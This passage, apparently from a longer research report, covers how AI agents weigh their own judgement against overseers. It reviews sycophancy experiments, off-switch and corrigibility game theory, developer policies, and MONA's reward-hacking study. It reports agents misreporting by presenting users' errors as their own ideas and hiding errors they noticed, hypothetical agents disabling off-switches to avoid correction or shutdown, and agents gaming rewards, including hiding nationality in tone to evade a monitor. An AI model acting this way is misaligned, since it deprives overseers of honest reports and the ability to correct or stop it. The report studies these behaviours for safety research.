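Experiments on advice come closer to measuring that gap. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a city. A second message then either showed the model its first answer or replaced that answer with "xx". The message also included advice attributed to another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. They estimated the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options, adjusted these to match its actual accuracy, and compared the changes in confidence with those Bayes' rule would produce.

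Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, changed its first answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see that answer and in 32.5% when it could not. When it could see the answer and got no advice, it never changed it, and its confidence was on average 21 points too high, although seeing its own answer gave it no new information. The effect disappeared when the researchers said that another model had given the first answer. Gemma then changed the answer 33% of the time when it was visible and 31% when it was not.

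On an easy task, picking the even number out of two, the model replaced 74.5% of the wrong answers that the researchers had planted as its own, so it was not just copying what it saw.

Even so, Gemma 3 12B gave contrary advice too much weight. When it could not see its first answer, its confidence fell 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule requires. When it could see that answer, the ratio was 2.0, after the researchers subtracted the boost in confidence from seeing it. For advice that agreed with its hidden answer, the ratio was only 1.095. When the first answer was hidden, the ratio for contrary advice was 3.40 for the larger Gemma 3 27B and 2.44 for GPT-4o. For example, a ratio of 2.58 would lower the coding agent's confidence in the rewrite from 80% to 21%, when Bayes' rule would lower it only to 57%.

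An adviser who is right 50% of the time on questions with two possible answers provides no information. Yet when Gemma 3 12B could not see its own answer, it usually switched to such an adviser's answer if its confidence in its own was below 77%. With an adviser who was right 70% of the time, it usually switched if its confidence was below 96%, whereas a Bayesian would switch only below 70%.

The table gives the average difference, in percentage points, between each model's final confidence in its first answer and the confidence Bayes' rule implies. Positive numbers mean too much confidence.

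| What the model received | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer visible, no advice | +21 | +14 | +14 |
| First answer visible, contrary advice | +9 | +1 | −25 |
| First answer hidden, no advice | 0 | −8 | −15 |
| First answer hidden, contrary advice | −30 | −34 | −31 |

When the two Gemma models could see their own answer, their confidence after contrary advice was fairly close to correct because two large errors nearly cancelled out. GPT-4o still gave in too easily. A test with only visible answers and contrary advice might have made Gemma 3 27B appear to weigh advice almost perfectly.

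Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may make models oversensitive to disagreement. Sycophancy, agreeing with a person because agreement is rewarded, does not explain the whole pattern, because it should also make models give too much weight to supporting advice. The researchers found the same tendency to stick with a visible answer in o1-preview, an early reasoning model, but could not measure its confidence. All these models are now old, and the task gave them the adviser's exact accuracy, which a working agent would usually have to estimate.

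### Taking a user's mistake as the agent's own idea

In practical work, users usually include advice in the request itself. In *XYEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) took tasks from six benchmarks and added a confident but wrong suggestion from the user, such as a mistaken diagnosis of a bug. For most benchmarks, a language model with access to the correct solution wrote the suggestion. The rest of the task stayed the same, and the agents were free to ignore the advice.

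The five models were three versions of Gemini, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5. The largest loss was on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 67.4% to 36.0%, a relative drop of 46.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 was generally the most resistant, but its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks, still fell from 90.0% to 75.5%. GPT 5.5's score on the same tasks fell from 80.5% to 64.0%.

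These losses alone don't show that the agents gave the advice too much weight. Every added suggestion was wrong, so even an agent that weighed users' advice correctly in ordinary work would do worse on this test. It is more concerning that the agents could have checked the suggestions and often didn't. Wu and colleagues used another model to classify the cases in which agents followed bad advice. Most often, the agents accepted the advice without any critical reasoning, which accounted for 54% to 89% of these cases depending on the model. They appealed to the user's authority in at most 10%.

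Agents also presented the user's suggestion as their own idea. In one task, the user wrongly blamed a login problem on how a form cleaned up usernames, and Gemini 3.5 Flash later wrote that it had "initially" thought this was the cause. In the two models that Wu and colleagues examined for this, the share of first-person claims like this one that matched the wrong suggestion was more than twice as high when the user had made the suggestion as when the user hadn't. This comparison allows for ideas the models would have had anyway.

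This could make a bad suggestion harder to remove. Kumaran and colleagues found that seeing an answer raised a model's confidence only when the model took the answer to be its own. If an agent comes to treat the user's diagnosis as its own, the agent may likewise defend it, though neither group of researchers tested this. An overseer who suggests a patch and then reads "I think a patch is right" may also mistake this for a second opinion and count their own view twice.

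Agents sometimes noticed that the advice was wrong but didn't say so. In simulated customer service, the Gemini models usually identified the problem in their reasoning, but in 23% to 34% of those cases they didn't mention it to the user. A general warning about misleading requests helped in most tests. It removed Gemini 3.7 Flash's losses on Terminal-Bench but hardly reduced them on SWE-bench Verified.

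### Giving up correct work when challenged

A challenge gives a model less information than a suggestion, but it can still change the model's answer. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) asked six models whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine or invented. The models reversed 4% to 11% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?" and 15% to 34% when the user said the answer was wrong. Jittham reports that average accuracy fell from 60.4% to 54.2%, and concludes that the repeated feedback common in agentic systems makes models more sycophantic.

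This is weak evidence about current agents. The models, which include GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are old and had no tools to check anything. The task was so hard that the weakest model was right only 51.5% of the time, and an agent that is nearly guessing has good reason to listen to someone who disagrees. The figures are also inconsistent. On average, the models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 19.4% of trials and from wrong to right in 6.1%, which should have lowered accuracy by about 13 points, not 6.

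A larger set of experiments gave agents work they could check. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, had five Gemini models judge whether a patch met each of its requirements, then sent them a complaint that named no failing case. The models changed their verdict to "not met" for 12.2% of the requirements that the patch met.

In Bui's remedy, the agent privately records its main claims, the evidence for each one and its confidence before it reads the user's reply. It then follows a rule for using the record. If it was confident in a claim and the complaint is vague, it keeps the work and asks which case failed. If it was confident and the complaint is specific, it checks the claim. If it was unsure, it fixes the claim or asks what the user means. Neither the record nor the rule worked alone, but together they reduced mistaken reversals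 in patch review to 0.02%, or 1 requirement out of 6,130.

The record helped much more when the models wrote it before reading the criticism. In a smaller test, a user wrongly criticised 75 satisfactory reports and calculations that the models had written. The models spoiled 54.7% of them when they worked as usual, 12.0% when they recorded their claims before reading the criticism, and 45.3% when they wrote the same record afterwards, with the same rule.

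Writing the record did not seem to make the agents stubborn. When a user pointed out a real error in another 25 drafts, agents that wrote the record first fixed 23, and agents that worked as usual fixed 24. Bui also tried telling agents to stand firm, in increasingly strong words. This reduced mistaken reversals, but the agents also rejected more valid corrections. The record did better on a balanced set of right and wrong hints. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, it raised the average success rate across the two kinds of hint from 71.6% to 79.0%. However, some smaller models that wrote a record in the middle of a task committed themselves to unfinished code.

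### Why the direction of the error changes

Whether a language model trusts itself too much depends on what it is doing. Models are usually too confident when they forecast whether their finished work will succeed. They hold on to an answer more firmly if they can see that they gave it. When someone disagrees, they often give the objection too much weight. For example, a coding agent might give its rewrite an 80% chance of working when such rewrites work 35% of the time, and keep to the plan all morning. It might then drop the plan when the overseer writes "that's wrong", and describe the patch as its own idea with the same 80% confidence.

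A single rate of trust in its own judgement cannot describe such an agent. Under Bayes' rule, the agent's conclusion should not depend on whether it writes down its evidence before or after hearing a complaint, or on whether it can see an answer it has already taken into account. The experiments on recording claims and on visible answers changed only these details, yet the models' decisions changed a lot. We can therefore tell that the models made an error without knowing how reliable the adviser is. Bui also found that a vague complaint lowered confidence about as much for requirements the patch met as for those it didn't. This is weaker evidence of an error, because an agent with no other information would have reason to doubt both.

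These findings affect how often Van den Steen's problem should arise. The problem arises only if the agent still thinks the order is wrong after hearing it, and an agent that overreacts to contrary advice may change its mind. If its confidence in the rewrite falls from 80% to 21%, it gives the ordered patch a 79% chance of success, and a larger reward for success makes it more obedient. But the agent will also give in when the order is mistaken, which is a different problem for the overseer.

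An agent is more likely to trust its own judgement too much in long tasks that it carries out alone. Nobody contradicts it, its earlier decisions remain in view, and the overseer's instructions may be many pages back. If it forms a new plan, it may be too sure of it and have little to make it reconsider. None of these experiments measured this overconfidence directly. To do so, researchers would have to ask an agent, both early and late in a long task, how likely its own plan and the plan it was ordered to follow are to succeed, then compare its answers with the actual results.

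Newer models mostly give way less, but the improvement is uneven. On difficult academic questions, mistaken hints made Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite abandon a correct answer 70.2% of the time, compared with 7.5% for Gemini 4.0 Argon, the newest model in any of these studies. From Flash-Lite to Argon, the rate of mistaken reversals fell from 28.4% to 8.9% in one of Bui's two sets of patch reviews but rose from 8.6% to 10.4% in the other. In longer coding sessions, Argon also made unnecessary changes to working code after 58% of mistaken complaints, though it seldom broke anything. Flash-Lite is a small model and Argon a large one, so the comparison can't separate the effect of newer training from that of size. All the users were simulated, and every model in Bui's experiments came from Google.

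Overconfidence in unchallenged answers has lasted longer. Argon answered 45.6% of the academic questions correctly, and its stated confidence had a Brier error of 0.438. The Brier error is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Stating 46% confidence every time would have scored about 0.25. When Argon listed the claims its answer depended on and rechecked the least certain ones before submitting, its error fell to 0.344, which is still worse than always stating 46%.

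## When an agent defers to an overseer it thinks is mistaken

An agent defers when it lets the overseer's decision stand even though it expects a different one to do better. A penalty can make an agent defer. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* whether an agent could have its own reason to defer without a penalty.

### The off-switch game

In their game the agent has an action in mind, such as rewriting the module, which is worth U to the overseer. U may be positive or negative. The overseer knows U but can't write it down for the agent, which has only a probability distribution over it. The agent moves first and has three options:

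- It can act at once and bypass the overseer, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The overseer then either allows the action, which yields U, or switches the agent off, which yields 0.

The agent wants whatever is best for the overseer, so both receive the same payoff. A rational overseer allows the action if U is positive and switches the agent off if U is negative. Waiting therefore yields max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. Whatever U turns out to be, this is at least as much as U and at least as much as 0, so the same holds on average:

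E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

An agent that defers to a rational overseer expects to do at least as well as it would by acting at once or not acting at all. It expects to do strictly better if it thinks the action's utility, U, could be either positive or negative. The gain over acting at once is the expected harm that the overseer prevents, so even an agent that is 99% sure of its action gains a little by waiting.

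The overseer's choice is useful because the agent can learn from it whether U is positive. If something switched the agent off at random, the agent would learn nothing by waiting, and it would do at least as well by acting or by switching itself off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mainly considered the agent's uncertainty about the overseer's preferences, but they note that the overseer may also know a fact the agent lacks. Their proof covers both cases, but it assumes that the overseer knows whether the action is good. In the rewrite-or-patch dispute, nobody knows this, and the agent thinks the overseer is wrong.

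### The deference threshold

The following example is new to this report and uses invented numbers. An agent is considering an action that is worth +1 with probability q and −1 otherwise. It thinks the overseer will make the wrong decision with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad.

Acting at once is worth q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. If the agent waits, it gains 1 when the action is good and the overseer allows it, and loses 1 when the action is bad and the overseer allows it anyway. Waiting is therefore worth q(1 − ε) − (1 − q)ε = q − ε. Between these two options, the agent defers only if

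q ≤ 1 − ε

In other words, it defers only if it thinks the overseer is at least as likely to be right as it is itself. (It also prefers waiting to switching itself off as long as q is at least ε.)

| Agent's confidence q | Value of acting | Value of deferring if ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The threshold is also the confidence above which a veto would no longer change the agent's decision. If the overseer is right 80% of the time, an agent that is 70% confident its action is good drops to 37% after a veto. It would then choose not to act, so asking the overseer is useful. An agent that starts at 90% drops only to 69% and would still choose to act, so it has no reason to give the overseer a veto.

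An agent that is 90% sure its action is right will act, because it expects 0.8 from acting and 0.7 from deferring. If such actions in fact succeed only 70% of the time, acting yields 0.4 and deferring would have yielded 0.5. The agent has the right objective and has applied the rule correctly, but its overconfidence makes it bypass an overseer who would have helped. Underrating the overseer has the same effect. If the agent's 90% is accurate but the overseer errs 5% of the time instead of the 20% the agent assumes, deferring yields 0.85, which is 0.05 more than acting.

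A penalty for bypassing the overseer helps only up to a point. If S multiplies both the gain and the loss, and bypassing costs the agent c, it bypasses when

S(q + ε − 1) > c

With q = 0.9, ε = 0.2 and c = 0.5, that happens when S exceeds 5. As in the obedience condition for bonuses, a fixed penalty fails once the agent places enough weight on the result.

This assumes that the overseer errs equally often at any stakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead model an overseer who makes fewer mistakes when more depends on the decision. The probability that the overseer allows an action worth U is 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more random choices. If this overseer errs 20% of the time when S is 1, the error rate falls to about 6% when S is 2. An agent that is 90% sure it is right would therefore act when S is 1 but defer when S is 2, because the overseer is then right about 94%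 of the time. Higher stakes thus make the agent more willing to defer if the overseer's mistakes come from carelessness. But the overseer will hold a mistaken belief about the software just as firmly when the stakes are high.

For an agent whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they show that the advantage of waiting over the agent's next best option is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

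Here π(U) is the probability that the overseer allows the action, π′ is how fast this probability rises with U, and C is the event that the overseer overrules the agent's best guess. The first term grows with the agent's uncertainty and with how closely the overseer's choices follow U. The second term is what the agent would lose if the overseer overruled it just as often but at random.

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, an agent produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was larger when the agent had more actions to choose from.

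### Unequal errors and unequal stakes

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption of a bell curve and allow any pattern of human error. Five numbers then decide what the agent does: the probability p that the action is good, the average gain g if it is good, the average loss l if it is bad, the chance w that the overseer vetoes a good action, and the chance v that the overseer vetoes a bad one. Rearranging their expected values shows that the agent prefers acting to deferring when

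p × w × g > (1 − p) × v × l

The left side is the benefit the agent expects to lose through mistaken vetoes, and the right side is the harm it expects correct vetoes to prevent. In the worked case at q = 0.9, these are 0.18 and 0.08, so the agent acts.

Suppose a bad rewrite would destroy customers' records, raising the loss from 1 to 10. The right side rises to 0.8 and the agent defers. It now defers until it is about 97.6% sure. Raising the gain and the loss together made a fixed penalty less effective, but raising only the loss gives the agent more reason to defer even without a penalty. This works only if the agent recognizes how bad the loss would be. If it thinks the records are backed up, it will use the old threshold of 80%.

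*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds the agent's learning process to the off-switch game. The human first tells the agent which options they prefer to others. The agent infers the human's utility from these comparisons, then acts, does nothing or defers. An agent that is uncertain about the utility always does best to defer to a fully rational human. If the human sometimes chooses wrongly, an agent with no uncertainty never defers, and an uncertain agent defers only when its uncertainty outweighs the human's errors.

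Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the agent learned from 30 noisy comparisons. Agents that kept some record of their uncertainty, even an approximate one, sometimes deferred, but an agent that kept only its best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, never did. The researchers conclude that developers should avoid building agents on models that do not represent uncertainty. In the worked case, a penalty of 0.05 for asking lowers the threshold for acting without asking from 80% to 75%, so an overseer who penalizes interruptions gets fewer questions.

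Benavoli and colleagues assume that the agent and the human know and share the same prior. They think this is unlikely to hold in practice, and leave open how their results depend on the prior. Wängberg and colleagues come closer to the problem by treating the game as a conflict, reasoning that the agent and the human may have different ideas of what is good for the human. But the human in their model still knows the action's value and errs by choosing against it, whereas an overseer who disagrees with the agent about facts chooses what they sincerely expect to work.

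### Orders the agent cannot explain

So far the agent has had a fixed estimate of how often the overseer errs. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), the agent works out what a person wants from a series of orders, each of which it can follow or ignore. If the person sometimes gives bad orders and the agent's model of the person is right, the best agent sometimes disobeys, and so does better than one that always obeys. As it learns more, it obeys less, until it follows only the correct orders.

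The result changes if the agent's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose the coding agent considers speed and test results, but not how easily the staff can maintain the code. If an overseer orders a patch because the staff know the old module well, the agent will think the order is a mistake. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, agents with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than agents that obeyed every order. Agents whose models included irrelevant features obeyed too often, since a richer model contains more possible reasons for an order, but they still did better than agents that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving agents models that are too complex rather than too simple, and making them err towards obedience for now.

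"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proposes a test in which the agent obeys its first ten orders and checks whether, judging from each order alone, it would have chosen the action the person ordered. The kind of learner used in the paper should almost always agree. If it often disagrees, its model probably can't express the person's reasons, and it should keep obeying. In the paper's simulations, agents that used this test did better than those that didn't when features were missing from their models, and equally well when none were.

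*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a gap in the test. An agent may record a good action and a bad one as the same action. It then predicts every order perfectly and passes the test, but may carry out the bad action every time it decides for itself. For example, a coding agent that records both patches and rewrites as "repairs" would think it had always agreed with its overseer.

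### Fully updated deference

The off-switch game belongs to a wider family now called assistance games. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* explains that in these games an agent must learn to serve a person's values without direct access to them. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that such an agent defers only while it has something left to learn, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference.

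In the off-switch game, the overseer's decision is the agent's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. In the worked case, an agent that is 70% sure its action is good, with an overseer who errs 20% of the time, expects 0.4 from acting and 0.5 from deferring. If it could block the switch, find out for certain whether the action is good, and act only if it is, it would expect 0.7. It would prefer this plan even if investigating reduced its payoff by anything less than 0.2. The agent's uncertainty doesn't make it accept being switched off, because that would prevent the investigation.

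If the investigation finds the truth, the overseer benefits too. The danger is that the agent learns everything it can and is still wrong. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that considers only three possibilities: people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When its makers try to stop it from making blue paperclips, it could let them, since they know better which of the three is right. But it does better by its own standards if it resists, finds out that they like red, and fills the universe with red paperclips.

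The same post reports replies from Stuart Russell, who helped design the off-switch game. He argued that the paperclip AI could go wrong only because someone had given it a prior that assigned zero probability to everything people actually want. An agent with a broader prior would remain uncertain, so it would act cautiously and ask permission unless it was already certain what the human would decide or the action was guaranteed to be harmless. He added that if the prior left out people's true values but included others that would give them 99.9% of what they could have had, people would probably still be far better off than through their own efforts.

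Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops learning when it expects gathering more evidence to do more harm than good, which can happen long before it is certain. It can also foresee that point and protect itself in advance. In his view, any learning rule that people can now write down would lead the agent to values far from human ones. A perfect rule would make correction unnecessary, but it would not ensure that people could correct the AI if they had made a mistake in the rule.

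According to the post, the central question is whether the agent can end up with a wrong model that no evidence will fix. Russell's 99.9% doesn't settle this, because he measures the error by how much value people lose, and Yudkowsky worries that a small mistake in describing what people want could lose nearly all of it. But Yudkowsky's claim about every rule people can write down is a prediction, and the paperclip example, with its three absurd options, is little evidence for it.

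A dispute that comes from differing priors raises a similar problem even when the agent understands the overseer's goals perfectly. Once the two have discussed the module fully, the agent has already taken the overseer's opinion into account. It knows the overseer will veto the rewrite whether or not the rewrite would work, so it learns nothing from the veto. In the condition derived from Wängberg and colleagues, w and v are then both 1, and the agent prefers acting whenever it is more than 50% sure. If it is 80% sure, stopping it takes a penalty of 0.6 times the stakes, the same as in Van den Steen's obedience condition with a full share. In the off-switch game, an agent has reason to consult the overseer because it can't predict the answer, and that reason no longer applies once the agent has heard, considered and rejected the answer.

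### Deference as a standing commitment

If an overseer wants the agent to accept such an answer, the agent's deference can't depend on its own estimates of q and ε. Suppose the agent never bypasses the overseer, even when it is 90% confident and the overseer errs 20% of the time. Compared with bypassing the overseer, the agent loses 0.1 per decision if its confidence is accurate, but gains 0.1 if its true success rate is 70%. The two policies do equally well at a true rate of 80%.

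The comparison is more lopsided when a bad action loses ten times what a good one gains. An agent that is 99% sure its action is good will act. If it is right 99% of the time, a commitment to defer lowers the average payoff by about 0.12. If it is right only 90% of the time, the commitment raises the average payoff by 0.62. The commitment is therefore worthwhile on average if the overseer thinks there is at least a one in six chance that the agent is this overconfident. The measured overconfidence of coding agents was often much larger.

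Carey examined what happens when the deference is built in. In his game, an agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the overseer knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in the agent's reward function, so that it counts the −50 as a gain. The faulty agent takes the risky action whatever the overseer orders. In 5% of games, the agent is faulty and the risky action is worth −50. These games lose the overseer an average of 2.5 across all games, more than the overseer can gain from the rest. Adding a shutdown button changes nothing if the agent decides whether to obey it. If the designers hard-code the agent to shut down when told to, the overseer can get 1 from a working agent and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. Carey notes that a mistaken prior would cause the same problem as the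 reversed sign.

The hard-coded rule fails if the agent can reach its goal by a route on which the button doesn't work. A large reward for shutting down does not help, because even a working agent then shuts itself down and does nothing useful. Utility indifference, which gives the agent exactly the reward it would have received by continuing, works in Carey's game if avoiding the button slightly lowers the agent's reward. It fails if avoiding the button slightly raises that reward, for example because the agent can put the button's hardware to another use. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify and the agent has no incentive to remove.

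A commitment must therefore cover keeping the switch working as well as obeying it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) writes this into the agent's objectives. The switch counts as working only if the agent shuts down after waiting for the human and receiving the reply "off". The paper claims that a small set of utilities is enough to guarantee corrigibility, meaning that the agent accepts correction, even in an off-switch game where neither side can see everything. The guarantee applies to an agent that maximises those utilities. It does not establish that training would give a language model such utilities.

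Language models could acquire a looser form of commitment, a habit of never doing certain things. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that this habit need not resemble a human virtue, as long as it leads to safe behaviour whenever the AI actually has a chance to go rogue. The essay acknowledges that an AI with long-term goals may still look for the nearest strategy its rule doesn't forbid. For example, a coding agent that must not rewrite a module could submit a "patch" that replaces nine tenths of it.

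### What developers ask of their models

The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 allows Claude to disagree with anyone, including Anthropic. Claude may argue its case and refuse work it considers seriously wrong, but it should not press a disagreement through deception or sabotage, or by resisting shutdown or retraining. Anthropic wants these limits to take priority even when Claude is confident in its own judgement and even when resistance would in fact do good, and it accepts that this will have drawbacks. It argues that people need an AI they can trust even though they don't have the model's evidence and can't yet verify its motives.

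OpenAI's Model Spec is its public account of how its models should behave. The version current at the end of 2025 sets out a chain of command, with OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from businesses that build on its models, then instructions from users. A model that thinks a user is working against their own aims should say so and then respect the user's decision. It may not adopt goals of its own, such as avoiding shutdown.

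Under either document, a coding agent that thinks the patch will fail should say so and then leave the decision to its overseer, whether it is 60% or 99% sure. But the rules describe what the developers want, and trained models don't always comply, as the agents that bypassed written payment rules showed.

One objection to a committed agent is that it defers even when its overseer is wrong, as does an agent held back by a large penalty. Milli and colleagues proved that an agent with a correct model of a fallible overseer would do better by sometimes disobeying.

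Accepting a mistaken veto loses at most the value of the action the agent would have taken, provided that stopping is harmless. The harm from obeying every order has no such limit, because an overseer can order something destructive. An agent can commit to accepting vetoes without committing to obey every order, and Anthropic's constitution relies on this difference when it allows an agent to refuse orders but not to resist being stopped.

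In the running case, the overseer expects 9 points from a patch, 5 from leaving the module alone and 1 from a rewrite. By these estimates, the overseer loses 4 points if the agent openly declines to patch, compared with 8 if it secretly rewrites the module. After an open refusal, the overseer can still ask someone else to apply the patch.

Refusing or stopping is not always safe. An agent halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system may do more harm by stopping than by finishing. An agent that is hard to replace could also get its way by refusing every repair except the one it prefers, and a commitment not to resist does not protect the overseer against this.

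The case for a standing commitment to defer is strongest when the overseer can't tell whether the agent's confidence is justified, and it weakens as the agent builds a track record. If the stakes are equal and the overseer errs 20% of the time, the agent should decide for itself when the judgements it is 90% confident in prove right more than 80% of the time. About a hundred checked cases would usually be enough to tell a true rate of 90% from one of 80%. If a mistake does ten times as much harm as a success does good, the agent has to be right more than 97.6% of the time. Distinguishing that rate from 99% takes several hundred cases, and few overseers could accept an agent risking customers' records that often.

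## Rewarding results or rewarding the overseer's assessment

A standing commitment gets an agent to accept decisions it thinks are wrong. An overseer can also change how it rewards the agent for those decisions. So far the agent has received outcome rewards, whose value it estimates from its own beliefs. An assessment reward depends on how good the overseer judges the action to be, so an agent that expects the patch to fail can still expect a high reward for applying it.

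### Paying for what the overseer expects

Economists call an assessment reward a subjective bonus. In the paper that introduced the obedience condition, Van den Steen also considers paying the agent a share b of what the overseer expects the action to achieve. (The private benefit that b stood for in the case of differing goals plays no part here.) The agent's belief strength is ν_A and the overseer's is ν_P.

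The overseer gives the ordered action a probability ν_P of success and the agent's preferred action 1 − ν_P, and the agent knows this. Obeying is therefore worth (α + γ)(1 − ν_A) + bν_P to the agent. Disobeying is worth (α + γ)ν_A + b(1 − ν_P) − c. The agent obeys if

c ≥ (α + γ)(2ν_A − 1) − b(2ν_P − 1)

The first term is the old condition, in which the agent judges the two actions by its own beliefs. In the second term, the agent judges them by the overseer's beliefs.

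Suppose the coding agent gets no share of success but has an intrinsic motivation of 0.2. It is 80% sure of the rewrite, so without a bonus the penalty must be at least 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The overseer is 90% sure of the patch, so a bonus share of 0.15 reduces the required penalty by 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12, to zero. The agent is still 80% sure of the rewrite, but it applies the patch because the bonus for the overseer's higher assessment makes up for the success it expects to give up.

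The overseer's confidence affects obedience here, unlike when the agent earned only outcome rewards. If the overseer were only 60% sure of the patch, the same bonus would reduce the required penalty by 0.03, to 0.09. When b equals α + γ and there is no penalty, the agent follows its own judgment or the overseer's, depending on which of them is more confident. This rule is reasonable if both are well calibrated, but bad if the overseer exaggerates its confidence.

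Van den Steen finds that subjective bonuses do better than pay for results only when the overseer intends to exert authority. To see why, suppose that in the running case the overseer can offer either 15% of the actual result or 15% of the result the overseer expects.

| Repair and type of pay | What the agent expects to receive | What the overseer expects to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, share of actual result | 0.03 | 0.135 |
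| Patch, subjective bonus | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Rewrite, share of actual result | 0.12 | 0.015 |
| Rewrite, subjective bonus | 0.015 | 0.015 |

If the overseer insists on the patch, it gives up the same amount under either kind of reward, but the agent thinks a share of the actual result is nearly worthless. The subjective bonus gives the agent four and a half times as much incentive to work. If the overseer lets the agent rewrite the module, a share of the result is the better reward. The agent values that share at 0.12, while the overseer expects to give up almost nothing because it thinks the rewrite will fail. A subjective bonus would encourage the agent to work hard on something the overseer expects to fail.

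A human manager also needs her employees to believe her assessment. If she keeps whatever bonus she doesn't pay, she gains by claiming to be disappointed. AI developers don't have this problem when the reward is a training score, because they lose nothing by giving a high score.

### Assessment rewards in training

Much language model training already uses assessment rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model r so that the probability of a person preferring y to y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The reward model then scores new responses. The people comparing responses usually judge how good a response looks and don't see what happens to anyone who follows it.

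Other methods apply the overseer's judgement to individual steps or actions. In step-by-step supervision, a grader scores each step of a solution as well as the final answer. In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which choose the action their overseer would rate most highly, without using their own forecasts of the results.

The training formula derived earlier shows what this does to disobedience. With an assessment reward added, the log-odds of disobeying change by

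(α(2p − 1) − b(2ν_P − 1) − c)/β

where p is how often the agent is in fact right in disputes. In the earlier example, the agent was right in 80% of disputes, α was 1, c and β were 0.1, and training raised disobedience from 10% to 94%. Adding an assessment reward of b = 0.5 from an overseer who is 90% sure brings it down to 23%.

If the developer drops the outcome reward, p disappears from the formula, and real results no longer correct an agent that is confident and wrong. Training on assessments alone pulls the agent towards the overseer's view by an amount that depends on how confident the overseer is, so the agent also learns the overseer's mistakes.

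### MONA

Developers may accept that drawback because an agent rewarded for results over many steps can learn to get the reward without producing the result. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking when it requires at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. The method the paper is named after, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, is meant to prevent such hacking even when the overseer can't recognise it.

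Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward plus all the rewards that follow it. Under MONA, an action a in situation s earns credit only for

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how useful the action will be later on. Whatever happens afterwards sends no credit back. The agent can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look promising to the overseer.

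Suppose the coding agent chooses a repair in one step and users test the software weeks later. The overseer gives the patch an approval score of 0.9 and the rewrite 0.1. Under MONA the agent learns to patch, even if every rewrite it tries turns out well, because its reward is a subjective bonus that doesn't include the outcomes of later steps.

#### Three experiments

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests and then code that did little more than pass them, so it earned high measured reward but scored poorly on hidden, thorough tests. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. Both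 versions used the same reward function and differed only in whether the reward for passing the tests also reinforced the choice of tests.

In the second experiment, the agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer perfectly, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than was possible without knowing nationality. It had learned to hide the information in its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA agent scored about as well as cash flow allows, and its decisions didn't change when the researchers swapped the nationalities.

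The researchers once accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent behaved much as before. The model already tended not to mention nationality. The loan experiment is therefore good evidence about cutting off later credit, but little evidence about the value of the overseer's approval.

Approval played a larger role in the third experiment, where an agent was supposed to push one block into a hole on a small grid. A camera ends the game when it detects a block going in, so an agent that first obstructs the camera can score twice. Agents trained to look far enough ahead did this, but the MONA agent didn't. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the MONA agent became less reliable at the task. Letting it look a few steps ahead restored its performance without leading it to obstruct the camera.

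#### When approval depends on results

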